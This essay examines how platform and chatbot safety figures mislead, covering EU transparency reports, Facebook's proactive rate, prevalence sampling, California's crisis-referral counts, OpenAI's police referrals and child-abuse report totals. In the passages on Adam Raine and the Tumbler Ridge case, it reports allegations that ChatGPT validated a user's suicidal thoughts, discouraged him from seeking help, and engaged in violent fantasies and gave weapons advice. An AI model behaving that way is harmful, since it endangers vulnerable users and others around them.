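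The entries are also often vague. Several studies have found that platforms relied on broad categories and usually cited their terms of service without naming the rule a user had broken. One of these, *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024), covers 131 million entries from November 2023.

Even if platforms recorded entries consistently, the counts would not show which platform is safer. TikTok filed 1.36 entries per monthly user in the first 100 days, and Facebook filed 0.31. Surveillance bias, where a platform finds more violations because it looks harder for them, could explain that gap as easily as a difference in harmful content or in the platforms' rules.

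At least one of the errors seems to have been innocent. Snapchat attributed several hundred entries to "trusted flaggers" before any national authority had appointed one of these expert organisations under the Act, but it already ran its own programme with the same name. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) notes that comparing the two sources reveals inconsistencies but does not establish that any platform intended to mislead.

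### The harmonised templates

The European Commission tried to fix the reports by requiring every platform to use the same templates from 1 July 2025. The first of these reports cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them with 630 million database entries from the same eight platforms.

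The templates made the reports much easier to compare. Platforms now fill in the same categories in machine-readable files, so researchers can compare millions of decisions with a program instead of copying figures by hand. But researchers also found large differences between each platform's two accounts when they used the program. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules.

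| Platform | Database entries (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

In principle, the two columns should match. They are fairly close for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, but YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Snapchat entered 1.76 million actions that followed a notice of illegal content in the database, but reported 2,961.

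Trujillo and colleagues could not determine which account was more accurate. A platform might have made mistakes, counted actions differently or used separate teams for the two tasks. The comparison also cannot detect actions that a platform left out of both accounts. Facebook and Instagram may generate both columns from the same internal records, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

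The templates also include the recall of automated moderation, which most AI laws omit. X reported 98.65%, Instagram 73% and Facebook 52%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. The companies more likely measured different things than differed so widely in how much they catch. A company that tests its software only on posts that someone has already caught will usually get a higher figure than one that searches a random sample for misses, so Facebook's 52% may come from a more demanding test than X's 98.65%. YouTube also reported 98.9% accuracy alongside its 0.15% recall, a real instance of the problem with plain accuracy shown in the example of 1,000 conversations.

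Platforms also broke the figures down in incompatible ways. The templates require a figure for each of the EU's 24 official languages, so that regulators can see whether moderation is worse in some languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of what people post.

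Even the number of users, the most obvious denominator, was unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Under the Act, businesses and visitors can also count as users, but 47 million is still 1.65 times the total of residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists. Google, which owns YouTube, complained that the guidance was imprecise and said privacy protections made it hard to recognise the same person on different devices. That explanation is not very convincing, because the figures referred to signed-in users.

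Some of these problems are easy to fix. Trujillo and colleagues propose that software check each file against the template before publication, which would catch a missing field or a wrong language code. This check would not settle what "automated" means, so the Commission would have to define the term, and someone would have to verify whether platforms followed the definition.

### Facebook's proactive rate

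For several years Facebook drew attention to a figure that it calls the proactive rate. Suppose its software finds *M* hateful posts that the company then removes, and the company removes another *U* posts after users report them. If there are *H* hateful posts on the platform in total, then

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{M}{M+U} \qquad\qquad \text{share removed} = \frac{M+U}{H}$$

The proactive rate is the share of removed hate speech that the software found before users did. It is calculated only from removed posts, so it does not measure how many hateful posts stayed up.

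Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), a blog post by the company's vice president of integrity. Readers can easily mistake the 97% for the share of hate speech that Facebook removed. Internal documents disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, contained much lower estimates of that share. In one, employees estimated that the company might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and 0.6% of content involving violence and incitement, according to Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content*. In a September 2019 post, an employee estimated that the share of hate speech acted on was about 2% and was unlikely to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Struggles to Stop Hate Speech and Will Continue to Do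 so*.

Both the published rate and the internal estimates can be correct. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. Facebook's software finds 388 of them, and user reports lead to the removal of another 112. Facebook has removed 5% of the hateful posts, and its proactive rate is 78%. If Facebook then assigns fewer people to read user reports, and those reports lead to only 12 removals, the share of hateful posts removed falls to 4%, but the proactive rate rises to 97% because fewer of the removals come from user reports.

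According to Gizmodo Australia's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and reduced the number of complaints, and some employees said this inflated the apparent success of its software. The public figures are not enough to confirm this, because a real improvement in the software would also raise the rate.

Gizmodo Australia describes the internal estimate of 3–5% as a share of hate speech views and attributes it to automated removals alone, while the internal estimate from 2019 covers all action against hate speech and appears to count posts. Neither is comparable with the 52% recall that Facebook reported for late 2025, which also covers other kinds of content.

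Rosen rejected the accusation that Facebook had misrepresented its progress. The company removes a post automatically only when it is very confident, to avoid deleting posts that describe or condemn abuse. When it is less certain, it may show the post to fewer people or send it to reviewers, but a removal rate doesn't count these steps. Rosen also acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and argued that the public should judge the company by prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Facebook said the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to 0.05%.

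Prevalence is a better measure of how much hate speech people see, but it does not contradict the leaked estimates. Prevalence can be low because a platform removes most hateful posts, because it shows them to few people, or because few users write them. A regulator still needs recall to judge how well the safeguards work.

### How prevalence sampling works

A company estimates prevalence by labeling a random sample of everything people saw, including content that nobody flagged. Facebook (2019) outlines its method.

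1. The company draws a random sample of views. A post that people saw a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post that one person saw.
2. Reviewers read each sampled post and decide whether it breaks the rules.
3. The company divides the number of violating views by the number of sampled views.

A sample of views can include harm that a removal count misses. People may see a violating post before anyone detects it, while it waits for review, or after a reviewer wrongly clears it. They may also see posts that nobody ever detects or reports.

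The main difficulty is that violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views contains five violating ones on average, but chance alone could easily make it two or nine. For a true prevalence *p* and a relative margin of error *e*, the sample size needed for 95% confidence is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{p\,e^2}$$

With *p* = 0.0005 and *e* = 0.1, reviewers would have to label about 770,000 views to get an estimate within 10% of the true figure. A company that wanted separate estimates for 24 languages would need a sample of that size for each one.

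Companies can label fewer views by sampling risky content more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose a classifier rates 10,000 of a million views as risky, and reviewers label 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the remaining 990,000. If they find 40 violations in the risky sample, they estimate 400 in the whole risky group. One violation in the other sample would add an estimated 990, for a total prevalence of 0.14%. If that sample had none, the estimate would be 0.04%. The correction is unbiased, but here one label more than triples the result. A regulator should ask for the margin of error and the number of violations that reviewers found in each group. A cautious company could also report the upper end of the range.

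### Labels, views and definitions

A prevalence figure depends heavily on who does the labelling. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in 1,000 as hateful, a true prevalence of 0.05% will appear as about 0.15%. If they miss half of the hateful posts, the reported figure will be roughly half the true one. The company normally employs or contracts the reviewers, so it can influence both errors through its instructions. Having outsiders relabel part of the sample without seeing the original labels would show how much the figure depends on the choice of reviewers.

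A worldwide average can hide a serious problem in one country. Outside academics who reviewed Facebook's metrics asked it to publish prevalence for particular parts of the world, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Facebook planned to adopt some of the group's recommendations but considered a few infeasible because of how it reviews content. Weighting by views also gives little weight to harm with a small audience, such as a serious threat that only its target reads, which counts as one view.

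The definition of prevalence can also exclude much of the harm. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) explains that Facebook's prevalence figure for bullying covers only cases that reviewers can recognise without further information, such as a report from the target. A reviewer who sees only a comment cannot tell whether it is a joke between friends or part of a campaign against one of them. Meta's objection about context is therefore fair, but it also means that the published figure is lower than the true prevalence of bullying. A company could also lower its reported prevalence immediately by narrowing its rules.

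An outside audit did not resolve these questions. Facebook committed to one in August 2020 and selected the accounting firm EY the following May, according to Sarang's *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (2020). EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that they were "fairly stated, in all material respects" under the specified criteria, as set out in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). The controls included calculating each metric at least twice, with separate programs, and checking that Meta's enforcement and reporting systems agreed (Meta, 2022).

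Such an audit gives good assurance against calculation errors and invented numbers, but a favourable opinion does not mean the criteria are the right ones. EY's opinion also covered the proactive rate, seven months after Rosen acknowledged that metric's main limitation. The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits with a wider scope.

A chatbot operator could have a language model label most of the sample and pay people to check part of it. This would be much cheaper than having people label everything, but a labelling model similar to the company's safety classifier might miss the same conversations. Reviewers would usually have more context than they do on social media, since they could read the whole exchange. The operator could reasonably object that strangers would be reading very private conversations, so it would have to remove identifying details first, which would also remove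 some of the context.

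## Counts of crisis hotline referrals by chatbots

California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report how many crisis referrals they make each year. Like a social media platform's total of removed posts, this number counts the company's own actions. A high total could mean that many users are suicidal, or only that the chatbot shows a hotline number to anyone who sounds unhappy.

### What operators have to count

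Section 22602 of the law requires operators to have a protocol for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a hotline or text line. Section 22603 requires operators to report "the number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" under section 22602 in the preceding calendar year, and to describe their protocols for responding to suicidal users.

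Under subdivision (b) of section 22603, the report "shall include only the information listed in subdivision (a)" and can't include anything that identifies a user, according to the text on Public.Law. The word "only" also excludes figures that identify nobody, such as the number of different people who saw a notice. An operator that wanted to publish a denominator would have to do so elsewhere. In its description of protocols, an operator could explain that it searches for keywords, or that it shows at most one notice per conversation, but the section doesn't require that much detail.

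Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Each developer therefore has to decide which remarks trigger a notice.

### How the reporting duty shrank

Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, and legislators amended it five times, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). The last amendment, on 4 September, replaced the figures operators would have to report. Governor Newsom signed that version on 13 October.

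| | Version of 3 July 2025 | Version of 4 September 2025 (now law) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' suicidal thoughts | Number of times the operator detected them | Not reported |
| Chatbot raising the subject of suicide | Number of times | Not reported |
| Crisis referrals | Not reported | Number of notices |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and its allies had objected to the July version. They argued that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose chatbots without much benefit to users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 July, replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts, so they probably tracked how often those systems flagged them. The analysis acknowledged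 that audits would cost money but said they would stop companies from "grading their own homework".

A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) warned that a duty to count users' remarks about suicide might be challenged as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, holding that this was compelled speech and probably unconstitutional. The committee considered the duty in SB 243 more limited, and the state's interest in preventing suicide clearly compelling. It added that Padilla was interested in narrowing the reporting section to fit the ruling.

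The First Amendment concern is the closest thing to a stated reason for replacing the count of detections with a count of notices. The California Legislature's *SB 243 Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the September version for the floor vote, doesn't explain the change, and it still quotes TechNet's complaint about audits that the bill no longer contained. A count of notices may be easier to defend in court because it describes what the company did, whereas a count of detections describes what users said. That concern doesn't obviously explain why the audits were also removed, which may have had more to do with the industry's complaint about cost.

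Losing the detection count probably matters less than it seems. It would have covered only what the operator's software flagged, so an operator with an oversensitive detector would have reported a high number under either version. The state would have learned something new about the product's behaviour from the count of times a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Companies would also have had a strong reason to undercount those cases, so the audits would have been most useful there.

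### Two chatbots with the same users

Suppose chatbots A and B each have a million users in a year, and 10,000 of each chatbot's users express suicidal thoughts. A's detector considers remarks in context, while B's searches for keywords. B therefore shows the hotline notice to novelists writing about suicide and students who write that homework is "killing" them, but misses a user who writes that everyone would be better off without them. Each user sees the notice at most once.

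| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users who see the notice | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Suicidal users who don't | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Other users who see the notice | 1,000 | 34,000 |
| **Referrals reported to the state** | **10,000** | **40,000** |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 90% | 15% |

B has four times as many reported referrals as A, and it misses four times as many people. An official who takes the count as a measure of help given would praise B, while one who takes it as a measure of need would conclude that B's users are four times as likely as A's to be suicidal, although the rate is the same for both.

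The count combines several quantities. If *D* users express suicidal thoughts and *H* users do not, then

$$\text{referrals} = k\,(rD + fH)$$

As before, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, and *k* is the average number of notices per person who sees any. The operator reports only the total. Because *H* is much larger than *D*, raising *f* by one percentage point in the example adds 9,900 notices, more than all of A's correct referrals.

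It would help to have reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that led to a notice. In a sample of 500 from each chatbot, they would find about 450 correct notices at A and 75 at B. Multiplying those shares by the reported counts gives about 9,000 correct referrals for A and 6,000 for B. Reporting the number of users would not solve the problem, because A would report notices for 1% of its users and B for 4%, so B's rate would still be four times A's.

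To estimate how many suicidal users each detector misses, reviewers need a second sample, drawn from users who saw no notice. Among 10,000 such users at each company, they should find about 10 suicidal users at A and 42 at B. These counts are rough, but the gap is wide enough to tell which detector misses more.

### What moves the count

The number of referrals depends partly on how often the operator repeats a notice. One operator might show a banner once per conversation, and another might show it after every worrying message. OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT suggest how much this choice could affect the count. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts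 or intent. That is roughly 9 million messages a week, based on the mid-2025 volume of about 18 billion.

One notice per person per week would total about 62 million a year, and one notice per message about 470 million. Some of the gap comes from OpenAI's broader definition for messages. The company also cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. Still, OpenAI could estimate how many of its users were in crisis, which is the kind of denominator that SB 243 leaves out.

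A single user can account for many referrals. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. OpenAI answered in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those messages counted as a referral notice, a case that ended in a teenager's death would have added more than 100 to the company's total. They might not all count, because the law doesn't say whether a hotline number within a chatbot's reply is a "notification" or whether only a separate banner qualifies.

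The count also depends on the detector's sensitivity, which the law encourages operators to set high. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary gave the example of a chatbot that fails to provide a required referral to a user who then has a mental health episode. An unnecessary notice carries no comparable legal risk. More sensitive detection catches some additional people, but an operator that starts out like B may send many more notices for little gain in safety.

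Geography could change the figure even more. AGORA's full text of *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, but its reporting section doesn't specify whether to leave out notices shown to people elsewhere. If 5% of a company's users are Californian, a worldwide count will be about 20 times as high as a Californian one. A company that counts only Californians still has to decide whether to go by billing address or device location.

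Referral counts also depend on which products the law covers. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, some video game characters and certain voice assistants. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it essential to cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because people form strong attachments to them. But in an April 2026 analysis, the committee described SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer multiple chatbots. On that reading, a company with one general assistant might not have to report.

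McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) that technology companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. If a state exempted a product, the company's referral count would fall without any user being safer.

Adam's Law will complicate the count further from July 2027. Its section 21812 separately requires crisis referrals for children, while the SB 243 count includes only notices under section 22602. A referral to a suicidal 15-year-old probably falls under both sections, but an operator could argue otherwise. The first audits under Adam's Law are not due until 2029.

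### Whether people follow a referral

Even a perfect count of correct referrals would leave out what users did next. There is little direct evidence on this for chatbots. In a 2012 study of callers to the US suicide hotline, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that about half of those referred to mental health care went on to use it. The rate is probably lower for people who see an automated notice in the middle of a chat, because the callers had chosen to seek help and had spoken to a trained counsellor.

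In a randomised trial reported in 2019, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock gave some users in crisis on Koko, a peer-support app, the usual list of services. Others also got a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using those services and tried to address it. The second group were 23% more likely to say afterwards that they had used a crisis service. These were self-reports, so the true effect may be smaller. But the trial suggests that the wording of a referral affects whether people act on it, and the counts reported under SB 243 don't distinguish good referrals from perfunctory ones.

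Operators could measure part of this themselves by counting how many users tap the link to a hotline. That count would miss people who dial the number on another phone and include people who tap and then hang up. It would still be more informative than the number of notices if the operator also reported how many people saw the link.

A chatbot can also help without referring anyone. In a Stanford study that the Future of Privacy Forum cites, 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group that could confirm this effect, but even if the effect is real, a referral count would not measure it.

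### AB 1988 and counts of paused chats

In February 2026, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, which would have given the Office of Suicide Prevention more information. The bill would have required operators to identify "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, through "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". This would have ruled out a keyword-only detector like B's.

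The bill's first version required an automatic pause of 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated such a statement after a warning. Pellerin replaced this in April with a stricter procedure, set out in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026):

1. After the first credible crisis expression, the chatbot warns the user and shows contact details for 988, the national crisis line.
2. After a second one within 72 hours, the chatbot stops conversing with the user.
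3. A human moderator reads the statements in context, decides what to do and records the reasons. The chat cannot resume before then.

From 2028, operators would have reported every credible crisis expression they detected, the duration and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response. The state would have learned much more from these figures than from a count of notices. If half of the suicidal users and half of the others who see a notice in the earlier example triggered the detector again within 72 hours, A would pause 5,000 chats, 4,500 of them with suicidal users. B would pause 20,000, only 3,000 of them with suicidal users. If B's moderators let most of those chats resume without further action, the state would have reason to suspect that the detector was raising too many false alarms.

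The report would still have left out the people whom a detector missed. The bill might also have given operators a financial reason to make their detectors less sensitive, because a notice costs almost nothing, while a pause takes up a moderator's time and interrupts a customer. Some users would probably also have learned to avoid saying things that led to a pause. The bill cites crisis counselling research on the benefits of interrupting rumination, but that research may not apply to chatbots.

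Two Assembly policy committees approved the bill 14–0 and 16–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026). It passed the Assembly and reached the Senate in May. Three committee hearings were scheduled for June, but all were cancelled at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June. GovBuddy listed no reason for the cancellations and no further action as of 3 July. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so the bill has almost certainly lapsed.

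### The case for a simple count

Privacy is a reasonable argument for asking operators for so little. Conversations about suicide are among the most private that people have with a chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that operators may already have to analyse and keep sensitive mental health information to detect users at risk. Counting notices requires almost no further information, because a program can add one to a running total without storing the conversation. Checking random samples for a detector's mistakes, however, requires a person, or at least another program, to read the chats.

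Referral counts are also cheap to collect. According to the California Legislature, the state's Department of Public Health said it could collect and publish the data with its existing staff. Small operators would find it much harder to pay reviewers to read thousands of conversations a year.

These arguments justify leaving out transcripts and perhaps sampling, but not subdivision (b)'s ban on other totals. The number of different people who saw a notice contains no information about any of them, and operators that keep user accounts could calculate it easily. The legislature could allow reports to include that number and the number of users without changing the ban on identifiers.

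A very low referral count may be enough to identify the worst detectors. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a companion app with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 people a week showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure could well be higher, since some people turn to companion apps because they are lonely or have mental health problems. If such an app reported only 200 referrals in a year, its detector would almost certainly be missing most of the people it should catch. But a count in the tens of thousands would not show that the detector worked.

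The first reports will also give the state a baseline for each operator, since most companion apps don't publish referral counts today. That baseline may soon be outdated, because in mid-2027 Adam's Law changes how chatbots must respond to children. An operator whose count rises that year may have more users in crisis or may simply have followed the new law.

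## Counts of reports to police and child-protection bodies

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier but had not told the police.

OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to alert the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, according to O'Leary (2026), a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister after the attack. About a dozen employees had debated what to do, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some of them urged the company to contact Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the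 University of Ottawa.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for police referrals. Reviewers now consider that a user may be about to commit violence even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to police if it discovered the account today. Under the new criteria, the same conversations would therefore add one referral to the company's count instead of none.

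### How the threshold changes the count

Suppose a company's staff review 4,440 flagged accounts in three months, and 25 of the users would go on to attempt serious violence.

| What the conversations contain | Accounts | Users who would attempt violence |
|---|---|---|
| A target, a method and a time | 40 | 8 |
| Apparent intent without a full plan | 400 | 12 |
| Violent talk without apparent intent | 4,000 | 5 |

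If the company refers only the first group, it reports 40 referrals and alerts police to 8 of the 25 dangerous users. If it also refers the second group, it reports 440 referrals and alerts police to 20 of the 25. The count is 11 times as high, although the users are equally dangerous in both cases. The looser rule alerts police to 12 more dangerous users, but also to 388 more people who would not have hurt anyone.

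Outsiders can't easily tell which rule a company is using. According to The Republic, when OpenAI explained in February 2026 why it hadn't reported Van Rootselaar in June, it described the test as whether a case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's April post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), uses almost the same phrase alongside the more flexible criteria. The phrase apparently fits both a policy under which OpenAI didn't report Van Rootselaar and one under which it would.

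Old cases can also inflate a new total. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the national police, the RCMP. Solomon said the company had already begun reassessing them (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Any resulting referrals would count towards 2026 even though the conversations took place in 2025.

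The count also leaves out dangerous users whom the company failed to recognise. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. In November 2026, *Mother Jones* magazine alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies with her in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If some of those chats took place after the ban, OpenAI missed a second chance to alert the police.

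### OpenAI's 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the announcement omitted the countries and agencies that received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, the totals for earlier quarters, and the number of users.

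OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 200 referrals would be about one for every 4 million users. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those users were planning violence. It could be low because very few people reveal such plans to a chatbot, or because OpenAI's software misses most of those who do.

Readers could also confuse the figure with one that OpenAI already publishes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 "emergency requests" for the first half of 2026. Authorities send these to OpenAI when they believe someone is in danger, whereas OpenAI makes referrals on its own initiative. The page has no count of referrals.

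OpenAI also said that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories as evidence. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

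The referral may have saved the boy's life, but it probably isn't one of the 200. He had been detained for 54 days by 13 August, so his detention began around 20 June, and OpenAI must have contacted the FBI before the third quarter began. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking is serious but doesn't necessarily involve a plot to commit violence. Even if both referrals prevented an attack, OpenAI chose the examples, and readers don't know what happened after the other referrals.

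OpenAI plans to publish more data in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to particular metrics, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

The first report will also cover a period in which the product changed. In October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat automatically if a user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause an account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Ending chats early could reduce referrals, because some chats would end before users revealed enough to meet the threshold. It could also increase referrals if staff treat an ended chat as a reason to investigate. Monthly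 figures would make it easier to see when the count changed, but not why.

### What Canada's bill would add

Canada's Bill C-34 would require each chatbot operator to include a count of this kind in its safety plan. The culture minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill before the House of Commons heritage committee in late November and cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of the harm it should prevent, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The bill would also require crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

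The count will depend heavily on how the final law or its regulations define a police referral. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI went through the FBI. If an operator told the FBI about a user in Canada and the FBI told the RCMP, some operators might count that as a Canadian referral and others might not. Operators could also count users, incidents or messages to police. A single investigation might involve one user, three threats and five emails to an officer.

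Reports about child abuse could have an even larger effect. OpenAI sends them to an American clearinghouse, which passes them to police. In the first half of 2026 it sent about 63,000 per quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals it made in the third quarter. An operator that included these reports in its statistics would appear far more vigilant than one that left them out.

### Child-abuse reports that the law requires

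The clearinghouse is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline reporting system. US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking when they become aware of it. By contrast, OpenAI decides for itself when to tell the police that a user may be violent. The reporting law doesn't require companies to search for abuse material, partly because a court might then treat their searches as government searches, which generally need a warrant. A company that doesn't search can therefore lawfully report almost nothing.

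OpenAI's totals for the first half of the year rose sharply from 2024 to 2026. The 2024 figures come from Park (2024), a letter from OpenAI to two US senators. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's child safety report for that period, and the 2026 figures come from its transparency page.

| January–June | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
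| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a *Wired* story, highlighted an 80-fold increase in reports between 2024 and 2025, but the number of pieces of content rose only about 23-fold. Reports averaged more than three images or other files in 2024 and about one in 2025. If OpenAI had still grouped files as it did in 2024, the 2025 content would have filled only about 22,000 reports. The company may have started reporting files separately, or it may have sent more reports that contained no files.

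Neither column counts offenders or victims, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user and counts an image again if it turns up in another account. OpenAI also files supplemental reports when it has more information about especially serious cases, such as ongoing child abuse. A company that investigates those cases thoroughly will therefore report a higher total than one that files a single report. Duplicate files are common across the industry. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

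Growth in ChatGPT's use explains part of the rise. OpenAI said in August 2025 that weekly users had roughly quadrupled in a year, which alone would have raised reports from 947 to about 3,800. OpenAI also released its video generator, Sora, in December 2024, initially letting a small group of users upload pictures and videos of people. In March 2025 it gave ChatGPT a new image generator that could edit users' photos. More images then passed through the company's scanners, so the count would have risen even if the share of users who upload abuse material had stayed the same. That share may also have risen, but the totals don't show whether it did.

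A new legal duty to report can raise a count. Reporting child sex trafficking was voluntary for companies until the REPORT Act made it mandatory in 2024. Online platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the new duty and considers the higher number closer to the truth.

### Amazon's million reports

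Amazon's reports for 2025 caused a much larger misunderstanding. That July, *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the CyberTipline form. Companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, but also for text prompts and for old photographs they found in training data.

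The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, revealed in January 2026 that all of Amazon's AI-related reports concerned material found in data collected for training. Amazon had checked images and videos from the public web against a database of known abuse material before training its models on them. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. For six months, the public had mistaken the reports from this precaution for evidence that AI was producing abuse images on a huge scale.

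People who checked the matches found that most of the images did not show abuse, according to Amazon's figures for the full year.

| Amazon's training-data reports, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Filed with NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as abuse material after human review | 4,376 |
| Retracted as false positives | 1,093,671 |

The scanner's precision was about 0.4%, meaning that about 99.6% of its reports were wrong. Its false-positive rate was still tiny because Amazon had scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged less than 0.06% of the harmless ones, and Amazon could have accurately advertised that rate.

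NCMEC complained that it could do nothing with the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they contained "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from or who had shared it. According to Pfefferkorn, who published a summary of NCMEC's reply to the letter, the reports didn't include the file or its digital fingerprint, and NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Amazon responded that it had deliberately set the threshold low to avoid missing anything and that it didn't have more detail about the source of the data.

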